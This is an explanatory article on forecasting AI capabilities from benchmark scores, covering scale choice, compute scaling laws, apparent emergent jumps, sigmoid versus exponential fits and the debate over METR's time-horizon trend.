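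### What the mathematics index and WeirdML V2 add

Epoch built its mathematics index from results on individual questions, mostly from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME (a set of practice contest problems) and the MathArena collection. Each question gets its own slope, so the index depends less on how test makers group questions into benchmarks. It still shows an acceleration, which supports Epoch's case. The critic replies that of the four main sets of questions (FrontierMath counts as two), only MATH Level 5 predates 2024, and that its slope is 30 to 40% lower than the others'. The critic adds that the bend in this index looks smaller than the one in ECI, though this is a judgement by eye.

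WeirdML V2 is the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. The critic treats it as a control. It is one benchmark with a fairly low slope and no join between old and new tests, and it shows no acceleration, as one would expect if the joins had caused the bends elsewhere.

Epoch AI gives a different explanation. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on working under those limits. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

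Both explanations predict a straight line on WeirdML V2, so we can't use its result to decide between them. A more useful test would be a single set of programming or mathematics tasks with a range of difficulty wide enough for the models of both 2023 and 2026. After any floor and ceiling effects are removed, scores on that test should bend upwards if Epoch is right, but not if the bend comes from joining tests. Running old models on new benchmarks would also help by providing more links from which to estimate the slopes.

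Some acceleration in mathematics and programming is likely, because it appears in a question-level index as well as in ECI and the time horizon. Its size is much less certain, and so is whether it extends to other kinds of work.

### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions don't need an interval scale. If B is ahead of A, it stays ahead under any increasing transformation. Some differences keep their order too. If C is also ahead of B, the gain from A to C is larger than the gain from B to C on every such scale.

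Time lags are especially useful because months are on an interval scale. If one developer's models reach each level eight months after a rival's, the lag is eight months whether the vertical axis shows percentages, logits or ECI points. If the lag shrinks from eight months to four, the follower is catching up, even if equal steps on the axis aren't equal gains in capability. The order of developers and the lags between them can still change with the mix of tests. A developer that is ahead on programming may be behind on images, and changing the scale doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

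Another reply is to use units that mean something outside the test. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of beating any opponent. This measure works well for chess, where being good mostly means winning, but less well for programming, where a system with 1,000-to-1 odds of giving a better answer than its rival isn't necessarily a thousand times more useful.

Hours of work also have a meaning outside the test, but equal increases in hours aren't obviously equal gains in capability. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same update was about 1.3 doublings.

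The hours also depend on whom METR times. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR timed people who were ten times as fast on every task, every horizon would be ten times shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would also change if their advantage grew with task length.

Bond and Lang recommend linking scores to an outcome that matters. In a later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), they rescaled children's test scores in terms of the education the children could expect to complete. On that scale, they found no racial component in how the gap changed over the first eight years of school, and they attributed the growth found in earlier studies mainly to measurement error in the early grades. Equal steps on their scale are equal amounts of expected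 education, and a scale based on later earnings might give a different answer. For AI, one could similarly link scores to hours saved or to what customers will pay, and each outcome would produce its own scale.

Forecasters can avoid some of the dispute by predicting when a system will cross a stated threshold, such as 70% on a particular test. People can check such a forecast without agreeing on a unit of capability. The scale still affects how the forecaster extends the trend, so the choice of scale is partly testable. If the three analysts from the start of this section each draw a straight line through their last two points, then for the harder test in year 4 the line through C gives 73%, the line through X gives 62%, and the line through Y gives 79%. The actual score will show which scale gave the best straight-line forecast, but a scale can forecast well even if its equal steps are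 not equal gains.

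## Reading scores against computing power

The trends so far mostly plotted scores against dates. AI developers more often plot scores against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. They can choose how much compute to buy, and they want to predict the score it will produce. Downstream scaling laws are formulas that predict benchmark scores from smaller training runs.

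### From compute to loss to accuracy

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives as

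loss = E + A/C^α.

Here C is compute, E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. In many experiments α is small, so even a large increase in compute lowers the loss only modestly. The law describes a limited range of compute, and the slope can change outside it.

The next step converts loss into a benchmark score with a sigmoid. The usual formula, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) states in a slightly different arrangement, is

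accuracy = c + a × σ(b(m − loss)),

where c is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the highest attainable score, m is the loss at the midpoint and b is the steepness.

Suppose a small training run costs one unit of compute and gives a loss of 3.00. The loss has a floor of 1.00, α is 0.05, and the test has a guessing score of zero, a midpoint at a loss of 2.4 and a steepness of 4. Larger runs then give these results, with the gains calculated before rounding:

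| Training compute | Loss | Score | Gain (points) | Extra compute per point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 8% | – | – |
| 10 | 2.78 | 18% | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 32% | 14 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2.42 | 48% | 16 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 2.26 | 63% | 15 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 2.12 | 75% | 12 | 7,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 83% | 8 | 112,000 |

Between scores of 18% and 63%, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal distances are equal multiples of compute, this range looks like a straight line. This is because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight and, with a small α, the loss also falls almost evenly with each tenfold increase, though neither formula contains a straight line. Extending the line from 63% gives 79, 94 and 109% for the next three tenfold increases, but the true scores are 75, 83 and 88%.

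The scores level off partly because the sigmoid flattens and partly because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The loss floor can also limit the score. If the test's midpoint were at a loss of 1.5, unlimited compute would raise the score to only 88%, even though the test has no faults. A different training method might do better.

### What a logarithmic axis hides

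On the straight part of such a chart, each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a line rises 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 30 points takes 100 times as much. A line with half the slope looks just as smooth, but the same gain takes 10,000 times as much, because halving the slope squares the multiple. Readers can't work out the multiple if the chart has no numbers on its horizontal axis.

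Toby Ord criticises charts of this kind in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. His example is a pair of OpenAI charts showing the accuracy of o1, an early reasoning model, on AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. One plots accuracy against training compute, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering. OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves" with both. Ord points out that both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so the straight lines show steeply diminishing returns. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum page on Ord's essays, describes another of them as a warning that this type of chart can be "highly misleading".

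In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. He said developers had already done this once, and he doubted they could do it many more times. If the remaining error is the loss above its floor, his figure corresponds to an α of 0.05, the value in the worked example.

In that example, a millionfold increase in compute halves the excess loss from 2.00 to 1.00 and raises the score from 8% to 83%. The return looks terrible when measured by loss, even though the model goes from failing nearly every question to passing most of them. Ord's point about cost holds either way, because the last 8 points used nine tenths of the compute. A logarithmic axis is right for checking whether a power law holds, but someone deciding whether to pay for the next run also needs the cost of each gain. On a linear compute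 axis, the table's whole rise to 63% would fit into the first 1% of the width.

Compute spent while answering can take the form of repeated attempts. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws*, earlier studies found that

−ln(pass@k) = u/k^v,

where u and v are constants. If v is 0.5 and the model solves 30% of the problems on the first try, then 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts raise the score to 55, 74, 86 and 93%. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent 30% chance, 16 attempts would already give 99.7%. Real scores probably rise more slowly because problems differ in difficulty, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. The extra attempts are also useful only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer.

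Krajewski and colleagues, who proposed the power law for −ln(accuracy) discussed in the section on scales, found that v grows with training compute, so extra attempts raised pass@k faster for models with more training. Using programming test results from smaller training runs and up to 32 attempts, they fitted a formula that combines training compute and number of attempts. Its predictions differed from the held-out results by 2.8 points on average.

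### Sudden jumps from all-or-nothing scores

Not every score rises smoothly with compute. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that large language models could do tasks that smaller models seemed to fail completely, such as adding four-digit numbers. They called these emergent abilities and thought nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, the score is p^L, the same arithmetic as for a long task that a single mistake ruins. For an answer of ten tokens:

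| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

Increasing p from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 points to the all-or-nothing score, going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24, and going from 0.9 to just 0.95 adds 25. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a p of 0.6 gets 0.6% of the answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero more often than not and appear to have no ability.

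Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

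Schaeffer and his co-authors then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two metrics that give full credit or none, one for multiple-choice answers and one for exact matches. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics anyway. They got stronger evidence by rescoring multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model, had shown sudden gains. The gains disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

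One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A ten-digit account number with only nine correct digits is useless. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this argument about tasks such as unscrambling words, where the number of wrong tokens correlates poorly with exact matches, which are probably what people want.

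This reply answers only part of the 2023 argument. Reports of emergence claimed that a score rose sharply and that nobody could have predicted it. Under p^L, the sharp rise is real for anyone who needs the whole answer, but a forecaster who tracks p in small models can predict it. The forecast will still be rough, because p^L magnifies errors in p. If the forecaster expects a p of 0.90 and it turns out to be 0.88 or 0.92, the ten-token score will be 28% or 43% instead of 35%.

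Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, to examine models at intermediate points in training. Performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, names modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as further exceptions. It also criticises the statistic that the 2023 paper used to detect jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the typical difference in score between neighbouring models. Four models with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump between the last two.

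Chance can also contribute to jumps in scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting values. The models' results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a jump between two sizes that would not appear if both models were retrained with different seeds.

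### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A continuous metric can remove a jump and still be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this difficulty through each step of scoring a multiple-choice question, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

The evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write, divides it by the total probability of the listed options, and marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions using the original probability, but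 for only 40% after the division. Converting the shares into right or wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from compute because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a 40% probability gets the mark if the wrong answers have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. To predict the score, you have to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change with compute, and general loss on text contains little information about that. The changes don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the mark only if one of them was competing with the right answer. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

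### Testing forecasts from smaller models

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores change predictably with loss. They re-examined the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the paper that fitted a formula to models' average error. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, had no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

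The 39% is a strict count because the group of tasks with jumps also includes tasks that improve along a hard-to-extrapolate curve, such as a sigmoid, the shape the two-step account predicts. These tasks are evidence against straight-line laws but not necessarily against sigmoids. An average over many tasks can also be smooth when individual tasks are not, so the result doesn't refute the earlier formula for average error.

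A more basic difficulty is that a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and his co-authors compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites a finding that helps explain this, which is that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same.

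Trends also depend on the details of the experiment. Of ten tasks that appeared in two studies, three had clearly different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in the other, which had used fewer answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Krajewski and colleagues fit scores directly to compute, skipping the loss step. Their evidence comes from 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the direct and two-step methods to the smaller runs and compared the methods' predictions for the larger runs, averaged over the benchmarks.

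| Method | Average miss (points) | R² on the smaller runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: power law for −ln(accuracy) | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct: more flexible curve | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step: straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-step: sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

They attribute the larger misses to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step magnifies. In the worked example, predicting a loss that is 0.05 too high lowers a mid-range predicted score by 5 points. But the two-step curves also fitted the smaller runs worse on average, so badly chosen curves may explain part of the difference.

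The all-or-nothing argument may be one reason the direct formula works. The negative logarithm of p^L is L × (−ln p), or the number of tokens times the loss per token. If the loss on the answers follows a power law with no floor, −ln(accuracy) does too. This can't be the full explanation, because the formula also fits multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, and they limit their claim to a fixed training method and mixture of data. Models trained only on C4 scored close to chance on code and mathematics. Extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a later result that supports direct fitting, in which a two-parameter formula fitted accuracy once scores on a task were above chance.

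A two-step forecast can still be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) measured loss on each task's answers rather than on general text. It fitted a separate power law and sigmoid for each of 17 selected tasks, averaged the predictions and converted the average into a score on CORE, the full benchmark. For a model left out of every fit, the method predicted 38.4%, and the actual score was 38.7%. This tested only one model, and errors on individual tasks may have cancelled out. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such formulas are too rigid because they assume that one average loss is enough to predict scores on every task. It instead trains a neural network to predict scores from the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's past results.

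### Sigmoids for reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for correct solutions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of correct solutions directly to RL compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

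R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the asymptote, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness. Because (M/C)^B equals e^(−B(ln C − ln M)), the formula is the logistic curve from the first section with the logarithm of compute in place of capability, rescaled to run from R₀ to A.

Their largest test of the formula used a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they had it attempt 1,000 held-out mathematics problems 16 times each. They fitted the curve to the pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the forecast. A power law fitted to the same data did much worse at predicting where the pass rate would level off, which was near 65%.

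| Data used in the fit (GPU-hours) | Asymptote from the sigmoid | Asymptote from the power law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 64.5% | 100% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 64.5% | 74% |

At high compute, the sigmoid and the power law are almost the same, and the power law also gave the right asymptote when Khatri and colleagues fitted it only to results from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The two fits differ when they include earlier results. A sigmoid rises slowly at first and then steeply, but the gains of a power law shrink from the beginning, so fitting one to a long steep stretch makes its asymptote too high.

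The forecast covered only one doubling of compute, and it extended a run already in progress rather than predicting the results of a different model. It also depended on training staying stable, and the basic method Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs gave asymptotes within 1.5 points of their average, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

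A is also specific to one model and one training method, so it is not the test's ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 52% to 61%, and larger models and longer reasoning raised it too. Some of these changes slowed early progress, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs could reject the one with the higher asymptote. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which limits how far the forecast applies to other tests. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

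*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that scores usually plateau only after far more compute than most RL projects have. It compared the sigmoid with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. This is unsurprising, since a straight line fitted to the middle half of a perfect logistic curve has an R² of about 0.999. But the simpler law has no asymptote, so a close fit in this range can't show where the scores will level off. The study's forecasts for mathematics were very reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those for programming and planning were less reliable.

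*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same sigmoid to results from a system that generates its own practice problems while learning to prove theorems. The fitted asymptote varied by only 1.1% when the researchers left out part of the data. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few points, but it could be just as stable if the sigmoid were the wrong curve. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the true asymptote, and uses the fitted one only to supplement long training runs. The curve also tracks the share of training problems solved so far, which can't fall, so it wouldn't show whether the system had lost the ability to solve some of them again.

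## Forecasting a bounded score

Forecasters without access to a developer's training runs have to extrapolate past scores over time, and a carelessly extrapolated percentage soon passes 100%. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published charts with exponential curves fitted to four benchmarks. One was GDPval, in which experts compare AI models' work with that of professionals. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a post replying to him, points out that the GDPval curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April.

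Steady gains in capability also produce S-shaped scores, so the S-shape does not support the post's further claim that AI improvement is slowing. The post's objection to the exponential curves is sound, though, and using a transformed scale resolves it.

### The procedure on three scores

The analyst corrects the scores for the test's floor and ceiling, converts them to a scale without limits, fits a trend, puts an interval around it, and converts both back to percentages. Before relying on the forecast, the analyst should backtest the method by applying it to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

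Suppose the best models score 30, 45 and 60% at half-yearly intervals on a test with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. With those bounds the scores need no correction, and their logits are −0.85, −0.20 and 0.41. The best-fitting line through the logits rises by 0.63 every half-year. It reaches 1.67 (84%) one year after the last score and 2.92 (95%) after two years. A straight line through the raw scores gives 90% after one year and an impossible 120% after two.

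A backtest on these scores can't show which line is better, because the two scales nearly agree in the middle of the range. From the first two scores, the raw line predicts exactly 60% for the third and the logit line predicts 61%. The scales differ mainly at the top, where the analyst has no data yet. The reason to prefer the logit line is that the raw line must fail within 16 months, when it reaches 100%.

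The assumed limits matter more than the small gap between those two predictions might suggest. Here is the same calculation with other floors and ceilings:

| Floor | Ceiling | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years | Months until the trend reaches 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 84% | 95% | 17 |
| 0% | 95% | 82% | 91% | 21 |
| 0% | 92% | 81% | 89% | 28 |
| 25% | 100% | 94% | 99.5% | 9 |

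Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% lowers the one-year forecast by 2 points and the two-year forecast by 4. If the ceiling is below 90%, the trend never reaches 90%.

The floor matters even more in this example because a score of 30% on a four-option test is barely above guessing. The corrected logits rise by 1.63 in the first half-year and 0.88 in the second. A straight line fits them poorly, so the forecast of 94% is less reliable than the others.

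### Intervals for scores and for dates

A prediction interval should cover the next model's score, not just the trend line. If individual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the forecast is

s√(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S).

Here n is the number of past scores, t is the date of the forecast, m is the average date of the past scores, and S is the sum of the squared distances between those dates and m. The 1 accounts for the next model's scatter around the line, 1/n for error in the line's height, and the last term for error in its slope, which matters more the further t is from m.

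Three scores are too few to estimate s. These three happen to lie within 0.02 logits of the line, although sampling error on a test of 200 questions is about 0.15 logits in this range. The analyst instead assumes that s is 0.2, to allow for sampling error and some real differences between models. The standard deviation of the forecast is then 0.48 logits after one year and 0.74 after two.

Converted back to percentages, the 90% interval is 70 to 92% after one year and 84 to 98% after two. The intervals are symmetric in logits but not in percentages: the first extends 14 points below the forecast and 8 above, and the second extends 10 below and 4 above. The second is narrower, even though uncertainty in logits has grown by half, because large differences in logits near the top of the scale amount to only a few percentage points. The central forecast of 95% is a median, and the mean is about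 a point lower because the low scores are further from the median than the high ones.

Scores look more predictable near the ceiling because they are squeezed into a narrow range, but this makes it harder to predict when a score will reach a given level. The trend in the example climbs by 31 points a year at a score of 50% but only 11 points a year at 90%, so an error of 5 points near the top shifts the predicted date by more than five months. With the same scatter, the central estimate is that the trend reaches 90% in 17 months, with a 90% interval of 11 to 31 months. If the ceiling might be 95%, or even 92%, the later dates become more likely.

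The first model to score 90% may do so before the trend line reaches that level. A model one standard deviation above the line would get there about two months early, and when several developers release models, the record-holder is often one that scored above the line by chance.

Records also rise in steps, which a smooth curve leaves out. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt counted six papers between the start of 2019 and July 2022 in which a language model set broad new records, or 1.7 a year. That rate implies an 18% chance of no such paper in the next year (e^(−1.7) = 0.18). A forecast of the best score so far should therefore put some probability on no change.

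### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

When the ceiling is unknown, an estimate made by fitting a curve to a handful of scores can be badly wrong, as the earlier section on ceilings showed. Before the curve reaches its midpoint, more data of the same quality may hardly improve the estimate.

Suppose a quantity y follows a sigmoid with ceiling L, steepness k and midpoint t₀. In its early part, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the sigmoid by this exponential gives exactly

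1 − y/L.

When the sigmoid reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential, and it is not 50% below until the midpoint. The table shows two sigmoids and an exponential, all with k = 1 and almost the same starting value.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
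| 4 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| 6 | 73 | 115 | 272 |
| 8 | 95 | 182 | 2,009 |

The three values are within 14% of one another in year 3, but by year 8 the largest is 21 times the smallest. A forecaster would need measurements accurate to a few percent to choose between the curves in year 3. For a percentage score, the forecaster can avoid this problem by taking the ceiling from an audit of the questions, but no such audit is possible for a quantity such as METR's time horizon.

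Ho and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Owen, note that benchmark scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the sigmoid. Their joined capability scale partly avoids this problem by adding harder tests as easier ones saturate. To backtest it, they cut off the data at the start of September 2024 and extended the straight-line trend, which slightly underestimated the following year's results. Every model that set a new record that year was a reasoning model.

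They had deliberately picked the least favourable cut-off date, just as reasoning models were arriving, so the small miss is mildly encouraging. But this is only one test, and a forecaster needs many cut-off dates to learn how large the errors usually are and whether 90% intervals contain nine results in ten.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. In their formula, the time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so the ends of that interval differ twelvefold in task length but are only about 0.66 capability units apart, or 14 months of progress.

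### A plateau dated to June 2025

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania disputed METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. METR had fitted a sigmoid to its time horizons and found a midpoint far in the future. Ge and co-authors fitted one to the 15 leading models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, so by their fit growth had already begun to slow.

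Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so it treated equal proportional errors as equally bad. Ge and his co-authors minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons most of the influence. For example, suppose a fit predicts 2 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon and 198 minutes for a model with a 180-minute horizon. The errors are 2 and 18 minutes, so the second counts 81 times as much as the first when squared. If the errors are measured in logarithms and then squared, the first counts about 53 times as much as the second.

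Their sigmoid had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential (calculated from the mean squared errors they report). This comparison strongly favoured the sigmoid, because they had fitted it to minimise exactly that error. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each factor follows its own sigmoid. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of several such sigmoids with staggered midpoints can grow roughly exponentially for a while, with each new technology sustaining growth as the last one levels off. On this account, growth stops unless there is another breakthrough of the same size, and they leave it to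 others to judge whether there will be.

The evidence for sigmoids over exponentials within this two-part model is weaker than it looks. The sigmoid version missed by about 14 minutes and the exponential version by about 54. But the exponential version could have matched METR's curve, which missed by 18 minutes, with the boost from reasoning set close to zero. Its poor result therefore comes mostly from the fitting method, which maximised the likelihood of the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of minimising errors in minutes.

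Ge and his co-authors wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. Critics who call the paper a failed prediction are criticizing a claim its authors didn't make, though the fitted curve can still be compared with later data.

The simple sigmoid implied a ceiling that was too low. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed midpoint, had a horizon of about 3 hours on METR's newer set of tasks, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 6 hours. But Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

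That estimate alone doesn't rule out a 6-hour ceiling. Its confidence interval went down to 5 hours, and the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, mostly because this removed a few research problems on which the model did unusually well. METR's later estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview makes a 6-hour ceiling much harder to defend.

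METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling GPT-5's 3 hours every seven months gives between 5 and 6 hours by February 2026, about half the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

The two-part model has been tested less, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Later evidence is mixed. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. In the same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. Naam argued that this length grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both findings could be right, because a computer can check the results of METR's tasks but often can't check those of real research.

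### Errors in the level and in the pace

The task lengths used to calculate time horizons are uncertain, though forecasters usually treat each horizon as a known number. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the other lengths were estimated. METR's March analysis found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

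These errors affect the level of the trend more than its pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the forecast date for any given horizon would move by about five months.

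The pace could still be misleading if some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, without assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

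The leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. If Fithian's curve is right, part of the growth in those years required little improvement in ability, and a forecaster who extended it to longer tasks would predict too much growth. But horizons kept doubling at least as fast after they passed 30 minutes, so under the same curve, ability must have grown faster in that later period than the doubling time alone suggests.

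### Does a trend last as long again?

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and his co-authors in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it will end just when somebody analyses it. His examples include the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates would level off, and yearly forecasts that the growth of solar power would stall. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed. The post also includes the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

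For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that today is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

s/(T + s).

Setting s equal to T gives 50%, so the median remaining life is T. The average remaining life is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long trends. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

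That number depends heavily on the starting date:

| Assumed start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, when Epoch's index sped up | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander says time should be counted from the last change in the trend, which favours the bottom row if the 2024 acceleration was real.

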